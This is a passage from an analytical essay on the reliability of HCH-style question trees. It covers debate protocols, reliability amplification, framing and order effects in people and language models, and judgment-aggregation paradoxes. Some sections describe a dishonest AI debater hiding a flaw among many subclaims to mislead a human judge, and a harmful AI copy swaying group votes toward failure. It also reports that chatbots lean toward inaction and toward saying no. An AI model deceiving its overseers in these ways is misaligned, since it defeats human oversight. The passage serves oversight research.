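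Noise makes the root's answer somewhat less sensitive to small differences. With e = 0.05, each level multiplies a small margin by 1.35, and ten levels multiply it by about 20. But this much noise also limits the root's reliability to about 94%.

### How precisely must Hugh's probabilities be known?

Researchers have had to measure this kind of fragility for a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. The hope is that the human can reach a sound decision after examining only a small part of a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat the argument as a computation M that consults an oracle O. The oracle represents human judgment, and it may answer at random. They call M K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input,

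|P(M answers yes using O) − P(M answers yes using O′)| < K × D

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' chances of saying yes to any one question. If K is 10, changing each of those chances by at most 0.001 changes the chance of a yes at the end by less than 0.01.

For HCH, K shows how precisely one would have to know Hugh's probabilities to know the tree's. For a computation of T steps, K can be as large as order T, but no larger. Hugh's chain, in which all 100 copies must say yes, is close to the worst case. If every copy is certain to say yes, lowering each copy's probability of yes by a tiny amount lowers the root's by almost 100 times that amount.

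The ten-level majority tree has 59,049 leaves, but without noise K is only about 58 when the leaves are evenly split. When the leaves answer yes 90% of the time, K is about 2.4, because that probability must fall by about 40 points before the verdict reverses. So the same procedure can be fragile on one question and very stable on another.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate, one system works through the computation and states a probability at every random step, and the other can stop it to challenge a probability. Human raters then answer that step's question repeatedly to check whether the stated probability is accurate. Small errors at many steps can add up to a large one at the end, so the raters' answers must determine the probability to within roughly 1/K, which takes O(K²) answers. This saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The constants are also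 large, and the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples even for K = 1.

### What happens to unstable arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit an argument that depends on every one of its parts by breaking an easy question into hard subclaims, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. For example, a quick test may show that a large number is not prime, though nobody can find its factors. To argue that it is prime, the debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which.

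In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error and on whether the prover named its direction correctly. If a single mistake is hidden among 1,000 subclaims and neither side can find it, the estimator can give each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, so it gains almost nothing.

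For an honest prover to win, the argument must be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the main claim's probability is off by at most ρε whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε. The original version of the paper used conditional probabilities in this condition, which led to an error in the main theorem. A version from July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability instead, so the condition now has to hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

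This changes what a vote can achieve. If three copies each err independently 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. But if errors always came in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs erring together 2.5% of the time, each copy would still err 5% of the time and the majority would be wrong 7.5% of the time. So ρ is 1.5 for a three-way majority whose correct answers all agree, and 100 for the chain of 100 necessary yeses.

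The corrected proof guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. For ten rounds of three-way majorities, this minimum is about 1/86. For ten rounds with 100 necessary subclaims in each, it is 1/10^22, which is far too small for a system to learn from.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an unstable argument has a stable version if enough independent pieces of evidence support every human judgment it relies on, since a majority vote can then combine the evidence. Asking the human more questions cannot establish that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to know this in some other way.

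If the prover has only an unstable argument, he loses on average even when the argument is correct. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe enough to do research inside an AI company. They write that the protocol returns no answer on unstable questions, so instability does not lead to false answers. If too many questions were unstable, the system would be safe in this respect but not very useful.

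HCH has no such safeguard, so a tree with 100 necessary subanswers returns a verdict whether or not it is stable. A rule that withholds unstable verdicts might be a sensible precaution when HCH is used for advice. But if HCH defines what Hugh values, withholding a verdict leaves his values undefined on that question. Buhl and colleagues avoid the issue by excluding questions that involve value judgments from their system's domain.

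More recent work removes the second debater but keeps a form of the stability condition. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI system prove its answer to a human who checks a few of the judgments it relied on. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this cannot work efficiently for every computation. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the human may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the human's answers change. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the human checks on the order of 1/ε answers. They don't need robustness if a low-degree polynomial can represent the human's answers, but there is little reason to think that Hugh's judgment has such a simple form.

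The condition now concerns how many answers change, not how far their probabilities shift. The ten-level majority tree shows how different these can be. If yes is correct and each leaf independently says yes with probability 0.6, about 40% of the leaves are wrong, yet the root is almost certain to be right because random errors mostly cancel out. But somebody who could choose which leaves to corrupt could reverse the verdict by changing two of the three replies at each level, which requires corrupting only 2^10 = 1,024 of the 59,049 leaves, or 1.7%.

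### Can Hugh remove errors faster than he makes them?

In his essay on considered judgment, Christiano compared this problem to computing with faulty parts. He thought the critical question was whether a step meant to correct errors introduces more than it fixes. His intuition was that a careful person could remove errors faster than they arise. In the three-way majority tree, that means keeping e well below 1/6, but a real chain of reasoning has no single number to compare with a threshold.

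In 2016 he proposed a step called reliability amplification. Three copies of an AI agent, each with a small probability ε of being harmful, talk for a while and propose one action each. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. The probability that two or more copies are harmful is only about 3ε², so the usual problem is one harmful copy alongside two good ones. If the good copies cannot recognise good proposals any better than chance, the procedure fails about as often as a single agent would. If they always recognise them, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε².

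Christiano wanted to alternate this step with ordinary decomposition, which makes the system more capable but less reliable. Suppose each decomposition combines ten answers, all of which must be good. If every answer comes from a perfect vote among three agents, the failure rate after one round is about 30ε², which is lower than ε only if ε starts below about 1 in 30. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, while a rate of 5% rises to 7% and then 13%.

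The good agents must also be able to settle on the same answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among them at random. If the agents who picked good answers cannot agree on one, there may be no way to identify the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Agreement is harder when the agents must make a sequence of decisions. Three agents may each start a sensible plan that the other two don't know how to finish, so choosing one agent's first action makes the group depend on that agent. Christiano thought the agents would need to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

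He also assumed that the harmful agent is no smarter than the others, since a much smarter one could probably sway the choice between two good proposals towards the one more likely to fail. And the discussion takes time that the agents could have spent on the original question. Christiano thought the proposal plausible but far from certain to work. If it didn't work, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful, trustworthy agent out of weak ones.

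The calculation assumes ε is the same for every question. In practice Hugh may be reliable on most questions but usually wrong on a few, and on those few voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and further levels of voting bring that chance close to zero.

### What does a vote find on a question of value?

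Suppose 1,001 copies answer a factual question and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is almost certain to be right, because the errors largely cancel out. Now suppose the same number of copies answer question B, whether the clinic's benefit outweighs the loss of the wetland, and each says yes 60% of the time. The majority will almost certainly say yes. This majority answer is the one Hugh gives most often when he considers the question once under these conditions. Calling the 40% who said no mistaken would require a standard other than the vote, and if HCH defines Hugh's values, there may not be one.

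The 60/40 split has at least two possible explanations. Hugh may have a settled preference for the clinic, with some copies tired or misreading the question. In that case, the vote seems to recover what he values. Or the considerations may be so close that he is torn, in which case the vote replaces his ambivalence with near certainty. The tally is the same in both cases, but the copies' explanations might help to tell them apart. One could also keep the 60/40 split as the output instead of a single verdict.

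The result can also depend on where in the tree the copies vote. Suppose a copy says yes to A 70% of the time and yes to B 60% of the time. If Hugh puts each subquestion to 1,001 copies and takes the majorities, he almost certainly gets two yeses and returns "clinic". But if he runs the whole two-question tree 1,001 times with one copy per subquestion, each run returns "clinic" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the majority answer will almost certainly be "wetland". If A and B were both factual questions whose true answer was yes, this would show that voting on the subquestions was the better method. But B depends on Hugh's values, and without some independent fact about them, there is no true answer by which to judge the two methods. Whoever decides where the copies vote therefore also decides between the clinic and the wetland.

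## Does the wording of the question change the verdict?

The calculations so far have all used the same root question. But a solution can return different verdicts for two wordings of the clinic question if Hugh himself would judge them differently, so it matters how easily wording sways people.

A framing effect occurs when rewording a question without changing its content changes people's answers. An order effect occurs when their answers change with the order of the questions, or of the options within a question. HCH has framing sensitivity if either kind of change alters the verdict.

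People can disagree about whether two wordings have the same content. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if the paraphrases can fairly be read differently. Hugh might take "save the wetland" to mean that it will be safe for good, and "pay for the wetland" to mean that the money covers a few years. He would then be answering two different questions and might be right to answer them differently.

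### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and a gamble with a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain programme, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

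Tversky and Kahneman explain this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Talk of saving lives makes 600 deaths the reference point, so every survivor is a gain. Talk of deaths makes zero deaths the reference point, so every death is a loss. Let v(x) be how good or bad a gain or loss of x lives seems. If each further life adds a little less to v than the one before, then, leaving aside how people weigh probabilities,

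v(200) > ⅓ v(600) and v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600)

The certain programme therefore looks better than the gamble when people think about gains, and worse when they think about losses.

### Which reporters come first?

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (Stark et al., 2020) cites the original report by Hyman and Sheatsley, in which 37% of people would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and 73% would when it came second. The order also changed the answers about American reporters.

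| Question asked first | Would admit Communist reporters | Would have Russia admit American reporters |
|---|---|---|
| About Communist reporters | 37% | 66% |
| About American reporters | 73% | 90% |

Schuman and Presser replicated the effect, according to Effortmark's *Book review* of their later work on attitude surveys. Stark and colleagues attribute the effect to a norm of even-handedness. They tested two classic order effects, including this kind, on 25,640 people in twelve countries, and both appeared wherever the conditions they thought necessary were met.

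Everybody eventually answered both questions, so the people who answered the American question first didn't necessarily give the more considered answer. People who have just demanded access for American reporters may feel obliged to admit Communist ones, and people who have just refused the Communist reporters may feel unable to demand access for the Americans. The second effect would explain why support for the American reporters was 24 points lower when the Communist question came first. A wish to be consistent doesn't by itself determine the answer, because a person can be even-handed by admitting both groups or by refusing both.

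### Do expertise and reflection help?

HCH is supposed to return what Hugh would think after careful reflection, so a framing effect would do little harm if reflection removed it. Professional philosophers seem like a good test of this, because they spend their careers examining cases like these.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

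Participants read versions of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown. On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% did when the options described lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Neither the instruction to reflect nor familiarity with framing effects made a detectable difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, which found no significant difference in the size of framing effects between groups of participants.

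The order effects concerned the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one death. In Switch, the person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills someone else. In Push, the person pushes a hiker in front of it. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when Push came first. The order affected ethics professors no less than other philosophers, and it affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion no less than those who didn't. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed these order effects.

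The order of the cases may also influence the general principles that philosophers might use to settle them. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing them as a side effect, was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The later study did not replicate this difference, finding 59% and 62%. It did find that 22% of philosophers who had read Push called it morally better to harm somebody face to face, compared with 32% of those who had read about a lever and a trapdoor. Overall, there is strong evidence that judgments about the cases shift, but mixed evidence that principles shift with the cases.

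The participants may have been responding reasonably to the words. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain programme would then be better under the first wording than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same pattern should then have appeared in the second problem each person read, where the words meant the same, and that experts should have known the numbers were exact. They allow that some other reading might make the responses rational.

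This result is discouraging for HCH, but the study tested a much weaker kind of reflection. Participants answered alone and, when told to reflect, typically took a minute or two per case. Hugh has days and can ask copies of himself to look for this mistake.

### What happens when people see both wordings?

Each participant read one problem worded in terms of deaths and the other in terms of lives saved, so the second answers show how people choose after seeing the opposite wording. These answers were always closer to an even split than the first answers. Across all participants, about 82% chose the gamble in the first problem when it was worded in terms of deaths, and about 39% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. The odds ratios that Schwitzgebel and Cushman report imply that about 60% chose the gamble in the second problem with either wording.

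The framing effect could still be present despite this result. Suppose half of the participants repeat the choice they made on the first problem, and the other half respond to each wording afresh. Among people who see the deaths wording second, 39% of the repeaters and 82% of the others choose the gamble, which averages to about 60%. The calculation for the lives wording averages the same two numbers. Wording still affects everyone in this scenario, because half of the people follow the wording in front of them and the other half repeat a choice that depended on which wording they read first.

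Hugh can avoid part of this problem by sending each wording to a different copy of himself, so that no copy has already committed to an answer under another wording. But the copy who compares their answers has to read both.

### How a tree could check its wording

Hugh can build a check for framing effects into his decomposition. When a question arrives, he rewords it in several ways, including some that seem to favour the opposite answer, and sends each version to different copies. If their answers agree, he returns that answer. If they disagree, he asks another copy to compare the versions and the explanations and look for the source of the disagreement. One version may add a claim, leave something out or invite a false assumption. Hugh can then correct that version and ask again.

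Tversky and Kahneman found a case in which restating the question worked perfectly. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the same two combinations with the amounts added up. The popular one was now a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, and the unpopular one was a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. All 86 preferred the unpopular one, which is better whatever happens. A copy who added up the amounts would have a good reason to overrule the original answer, and Hugh would surely accept the correction.

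Suppose the fund's file always includes the same two facts. The clinic would prevent about 30 deaths, and a wetland some miles away will disappear unless the fund pays to save it. Only the question on the last line changes. In the lives wording, it is "Should the fund save 30 lives by building the clinic?" In the habitat wording, it is "Should the fund destroy a rare bird's habitat to build the clinic?" A yes means "clinic" in both cases. If 80% of copies answer yes to the lives wording and 20% to the habitat wording, and Hugh takes the majority answer of 1,001 copies, the tree almost certainly returns "clinic" for the first wording and "wetland" for the second.

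Hugh asks another copy to compare the explanations, and it notices that many of those who said no imagined the fund draining the wetland to make room for the clinic. Nothing in the file supports this. The wetland will disappear for other reasons, and the fund would merely fail to prevent it. Hugh decides that "destroy" is misleading and changes the line to "Should the fund build the clinic and let a rare bird's habitat disappear?" If 75% of copies now say yes, the majority answer is "clinic" under both wordings, and the check has removed the framing effect from the verdict.

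This works because Hugh himself rejects one of the wordings. He doesn't need anyone else's view of which is right, so the corrected verdict still seems to be his own. But the check depends on his noticing the problem, and copies who start from the same state may all miss the same misleading word.

### When both wordings still seem fair

Suppose instead that, after the correction, the copies understand the facts but only 35% say yes to the habitat wording. Those who read about lives think first of the patients, and those who read about the habitat think first of something nobody could restore. Hugh reads both sets of explanations and finds no mistake in either. The tree still returns "clinic" under one wording and "wetland" under the other.

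Hugh could ask a copy to read both wordings and then decide. If the copy gives the same answer whichever wording he reads first, there is good reason to treat that answer as Hugh's considered view. But he may tend to say "clinic" when he reads about lives first and "wetland" when he reads about the habitat first. The answer would then depend on the reading order, and asking another copy to compare the two orders might lead to the same problem again. A depth budget would limit how many times Hugh could repeat this, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

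Averaging over several wordings still requires choosing how to weight them. If Hugh uses three versions of the lives wording and one of the habitat wording, and copies respond the same way to all versions of a kind, the average share of yeses is about 69%. With one lives version and three habitat versions, it is about 46%. Any rule for weighting the wordings would need its own justification. Hugh's list of versions may also depend on the one he received, since reading about a bird's habitat may make it easier to think of other sentences about habitats. Two trees could then follow the same procedure and still disagree because the fund worded their root questions differently.

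Hugh could make the tree consistent by translating every question into a standard form before thinking about it. For example, he could list the two options in alphabetical order and describe what each would save. Two wordings that led to the same standard form would then always get the same verdict. But a form that described what each option would sacrifice could be just as consistent and lead to the opposite verdict, in which case the choice of form would determine whether the tree favored the clinic or the wetland.

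Tversky and Kahneman describe a less contrived case, in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people about a vaccine that lowers the risk of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. Tversky and Kahneman comment that it is hard to tell whether people value eliminating a risk too much or reducing one too little. Both descriptions are accurate, and the conflict between the two answers doesn't show which one to give up.

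If the fund wants advice, the tree's answer could be that Hugh favours the clinic when he thinks first about lives and the wetland when he thinks first about the habitat. The fund might find this more useful than a one-word answer. But if HCH is used to define what Hugh values, this answer doesn't determine which of the two he prefers.

### Language models in place of Hugh

Anyone who builds a tree like this will probably use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of Hugh. Researchers have found that the models' moral judgments also depend on wording, though often in ways that people's do not.

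*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. The first experiment had 285 American participants and 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In later experiments, with 474 and 491 people, most models also leaned towards answering no, however the researchers phrased the question.

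404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the effect of wording with a man on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether he should leave the call to help, and the other asks whether he should stay on it. A model that answers no to both contradicts itself. In everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum, the average gap between such paired answers was 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

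In a further experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). So these biases probably come from how companies train chatbots, not from the human text the models learned from.

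A model's "no" may reflect a rejection of the proposal, or only a bias towards the word "no" or the option printed last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in 1.35 million trials with ten more recent models. The questions asked whether a model approved or opposed an action, listed yes and no in both orders, and sometimes used neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards no, nearly all of it due to the word and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only 0.08 on the same test, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. This model would have passed a check that reversed the question and looked for a contradiction.

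The same could happen in Hugh's tree. If every wording on his list shares a feature that sways the copies, their answers may all agree, and the check will not detect the feature's effect.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed the stories instead of the answer format. They took 2,939 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign blame. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about how often the models disagreed with themselves on unedited posts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict, although a model might still reasonably infer something from who is telling the story.

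The rules for answering also mattered. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Similarly, in HCH, a rule about how the copies write their replies could change the result even if the fund never reworded its question.

Extra reasoning helped unevenly. In Huang's experiment, it greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias, but in another model it reduced only the effect of position, not the effect of the word. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models designed to reason at length, which still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

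### What carries over to human copies?

The models' bias toward particular words and positions tells us little about Hugh. People show much less of the yes-no bias, and the models' version probably comes from a kind of training that Hugh never had. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether order and wording effects in general are larger in models than in people. Models and people can also respond differently to the same change in context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), three changes to the context of a dilemma each made people more willing to break a moral rule. Spelling out the good consequences affected people less than the other changes did, but it had the largest effect on most models.

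A finding that probably does carry over is that wording matters most when the answer is already close. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models changed their verdict 54% of the time when they had originally blamed nobody, but only 8.9% of the time when they had blamed the other person. Huang found the same pattern and fitted a simple formula to it. Let θ be how strongly a model favours an action, m how far the wording shifts it, and s how gradually its answers change from no to yes. The chance that it endorses the action is

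σ((θ + m)/s) under one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the other,

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero.

For Hugh, with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a fairly strong preference of θ = 0.5 gives yes 98% of the time under one wording and 73% under the other. A weak preference of θ = 0.1 gives yes 88% and 27% of the time. A majority vote among many copies would therefore return yes under both wordings when the preference is fairly strong, but opposite answers when it is weak. In general, rewording reverses the majority verdict only if the shift m is larger than |θ|, the strength of the preference. Adding more copies to the vote doesn't prevent the reversal, because it only makes the majority answer under each wording more certain.

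Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley ratings fit this pattern, though they cover only three cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is morally neutral, Switch averaged 3.7, and its rating shifted by a full point depending on whether it came first or second. The trapdoor case averaged 4.5 and shifted by half a point, and Push averaged 5.3 and shifted by 0.3. If Hugh is similar, changing the wording will rarely make him endorse something he finds plainly wrong, but it may often determine whether he chooses a clinic or a wetland.

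Huang's remedy for the effects of answer format, which is to let the models state their decisions in their own words, also suits human copies. Two independent AI judges agreed on 99.3% of the decisions stated this way, and the decisions closely matched the preferences that the models showed on graded scales. Hugh's copies can already write as much as they like, so they don't have to reduce their judgment to yes or no. But Huang never changed the stories themselves, so free text may not reduce the effect of a difference in emphasis like the one between lives and habitat.

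These effects are also much easier to measure in a model than in a person. A researcher can put two wordings to the same model thousands of times, with no memory carried over between trials. The copies in HCH would also start afresh, but the real Hugh remembers what he has just read. Comparing separate groups of people, as Tversky and Kahneman did, avoids this problem but shows only the average effect of wording, which may differ from its effect on Hugh.

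## Does the way a question is split into parts change the verdict?

Even when every copy reads a question in the same words, Hugh decides which questions the copies receive. He can ask one copy the whole clinic question, or send A (would people make good use of the clinic?) and B (would its benefit outweigh the loss of the wetland?) to separate copies. The two procedures can lead to different verdicts even if no copy is biased or makes a mistake.

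Suppose the fund's file doesn't give the clinic's size, so each copy imagines it for himself. A third of the copies picture a small clinic. They expect people to fill it every day, but think it would do too little good to justify losing the wetland, so they accept only A. Another third picture a large specialist clinic. They expect it to stand half empty, but think its few patients would gain enough to outweigh the loss of the wetland, so they accept only B. The remaining third picture something in between and accept both.

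A copy who gets the whole question pictures one clinic and judges it on both counts, so he favours the clinic with probability 1/3. If Hugh splits the question, the copies at A and B each say yes with probability 2/3. They choose their pictures independently, so both say yes with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In three-quarters of these cases, the two copies have different clinics in mind. For example, one may have approved of how busy a small clinic would be, while the other approved of how much good a large one would do.

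Voting widens the gap:

| What Hugh does | Chance of "clinic" |
|---|---|
| Asks one copy the whole question | 1/3 |
| Asks one copy about A and another about B | 4/9 |
| Takes the majority of 1,001 copies on the whole question | almost 0 |
| Takes the majority of 1,001 copies on A, and again on B | almost 1 |

In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + c

where c is the covariance, which measures how far one copy's answers to A and B tend to go together. Here c is −1/9, because a copy who rejects one part always accepts the other. If half the copies accepted both parts and half accepted neither, c would be +1/4, and splitting the question would lower the chance of "clinic" from 1/2 to 1/4. Splitting makes no difference to a single run only when c is zero. The stability condition from the work on debate doesn't help, because it limits the damage from small errors in the subanswers, and these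 copies make none.

### Three judges and a contract

Courts have the same problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, he loses, because two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach.

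Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit describe a broader problem they call the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions can produce an inconsistent set of answers even if every voter is consistent. Mongin (2012) insists on keeping the two problems separate. The doctrinal paradox matters more directly for HCH, since the tree returns only one answer and two reasonable procedures give different answers.

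Majority votes on the parts of a question can contradict even a unanimous answer to the whole. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though every condition has majority support.

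Suppose Hugh's question has 100 necessary conditions, and each copy rejects exactly one of them, chosen at random. A copy who considers the whole question always says no. If a different fresh copy considers each condition, all 100 copies say yes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If Hugh takes a majority vote on each condition, the tree's answer is almost certainly yes.

### Do copies of one person escape the impossibility result?

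List and Pettit proved that majority voting is only one of many rules with this flaw. They consider any rule that turns individual yes/no judgments into collective ones. The propositions must include at least two separate claims, such as A and B, together with "A and B" and its negation. Three conditions apply to the rule:

- Universal domain: it accepts any combination of individual judgments, as long as each individual is rational.
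- Anonymity: swapping individuals makes no difference to the result.
- Systematicity: the collective answer on a proposition depends only on the individual answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No such rule always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if the group accepts each proposition or its negation, and deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

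Anonymity seems a natural condition for Hugh's copies, since nothing distinguishes one from another in advance. Hugh could still give up the condition by picking one copy at random and adopting all of that copy's answers. The result would always be consistent, and the tree would return "clinic" a third of the time, as it does when one copy considers the whole question. But this works only if one copy can answer all the parts.

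Universal domain is less certain. If the copies never answered at random, they would all agree and the problem would disappear. Copies of one person may also disagree in a more orderly way than strangers do. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that unidimensional alignment is enough to avoid the paradox. This means that the individuals can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of individuals, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition. If Hugh's copies differed only in how optimistic they were about the clinic, they might meet this requirement, with the most optimistic accepting both parts and the least optimistic accepting neither.

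The copies who picture different clinics don't meet this condition, even though their clinics differ only in size. If the copies are ordered from the smallest clinic to the largest, those in the middle accept "A and B" and those at both ends reject it. No other order works either. So copies can share a starting state, and even differ in only one respect, and still fail to meet the condition.

Hugh does not have to respect systematicity. In the original tree, he gives A and B priority and lets their answers determine the verdict. List and Pettit recommend this approach wherever a group can agree on which propositions should come first, but they note that people often disagree about this. Hugh's own priorities may also vary, and on some occasions he may be surer that the fund should save the wetland than he is about A or B. He could then start from that conviction and, if he accepts A, conclude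 that B is false.

Finally, Hugh could give up completeness and accept a proposition only if it has overwhelming support. List and Pettit report that the accepted propositions are always consistent if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. Here the propositions are A, B and "A and B", so k is 3 and each needs more than two-thirds of the votes. If exactly a third of the copies picture each clinic, then A, B and the negation of "A and B" each get exactly two-thirds, so Hugh accepts none of them and leaves all three questions unanswered.

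### The order in which Hugh settles things

Subquestions often come one after another, and a copy may have to treat earlier answers as settled. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studied a person who considers propositions one at a time. This person accepts whatever he is inclined to accept unless it conflicts with something he has already accepted, in which case he keeps the earlier commitment.

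In List's example, a man is inclined to accept four claims: young people should be free to choose their own plans after school; if they should, compulsory national service is not justifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. If he considers freedom first, he validly infers that national service is unjustifiable, but if he considers crime first, he validly infers that it is justifiable.

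List proved that two orders can lead to opposite conclusions about a proposition if and only if the person's initial inclinations contain two internally consistent sets of claims, one implying the proposition and the other its negation. A perfectly coherent Hugh would therefore never reach opposite conclusions. But a real person has many inclinations and has never compared most of them, so such conflicts are probably common.

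*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to framing effects. It treats a person as considering several background propositions along with the one he has to decide. In the previous section's example, the wording that mentions lives may lead Hugh to first settle how important it is to save patients, and the wording that mentions a habitat may lead him to start with the importance of what can't be restored. A node that writes subquestions has the same kind of influence over the copies below it. List calls someone in this position an agenda-setter, who can change the outcome without changing anyone's views.

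Hugh can do better than List's rule by revisiting his earlier answers when a conflict appears, but some copy has to see both arguments. If the argument from freedom and the argument from crime are in different branches, and each branch returns only its conclusion, Hugh will learn that the conclusions conflict but not which claims cause the conflict. Once he does know, he still has to decide which claim to give up, and he can't do that by logic alone.

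Even if each copy's views are coherent, the order in which questions are settled can change the verdict. In an example that List adapts from Pettit, three ministers must decide on spending and taxes. Each wants to raise spending on two of education, health and defence, and each of the three increases has majority support. All the ministers oppose higher taxes, and all agree that raising spending in all three areas would require them. Each minister's views are therefore consistent. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the increase, approve more money for education and health, and must then refuse it for defence. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all three spending increases and must raise taxes. List proved that no rule avoids this dependence on order for every combination of consistent views if it gives everybody equal weight and always reaches a decision on every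 proposition.

### Listing the possibilities

So far the copies have answered a sub-question the same way whether or not they saw it as part of a larger question. Real people often don't. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Unpacking a description, by listing some of the cases it covers, usually makes people judge the event more likely. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although both describe the same event. The list may remind people of cases they had forgotten or draw more attention to cases they already had in mind.

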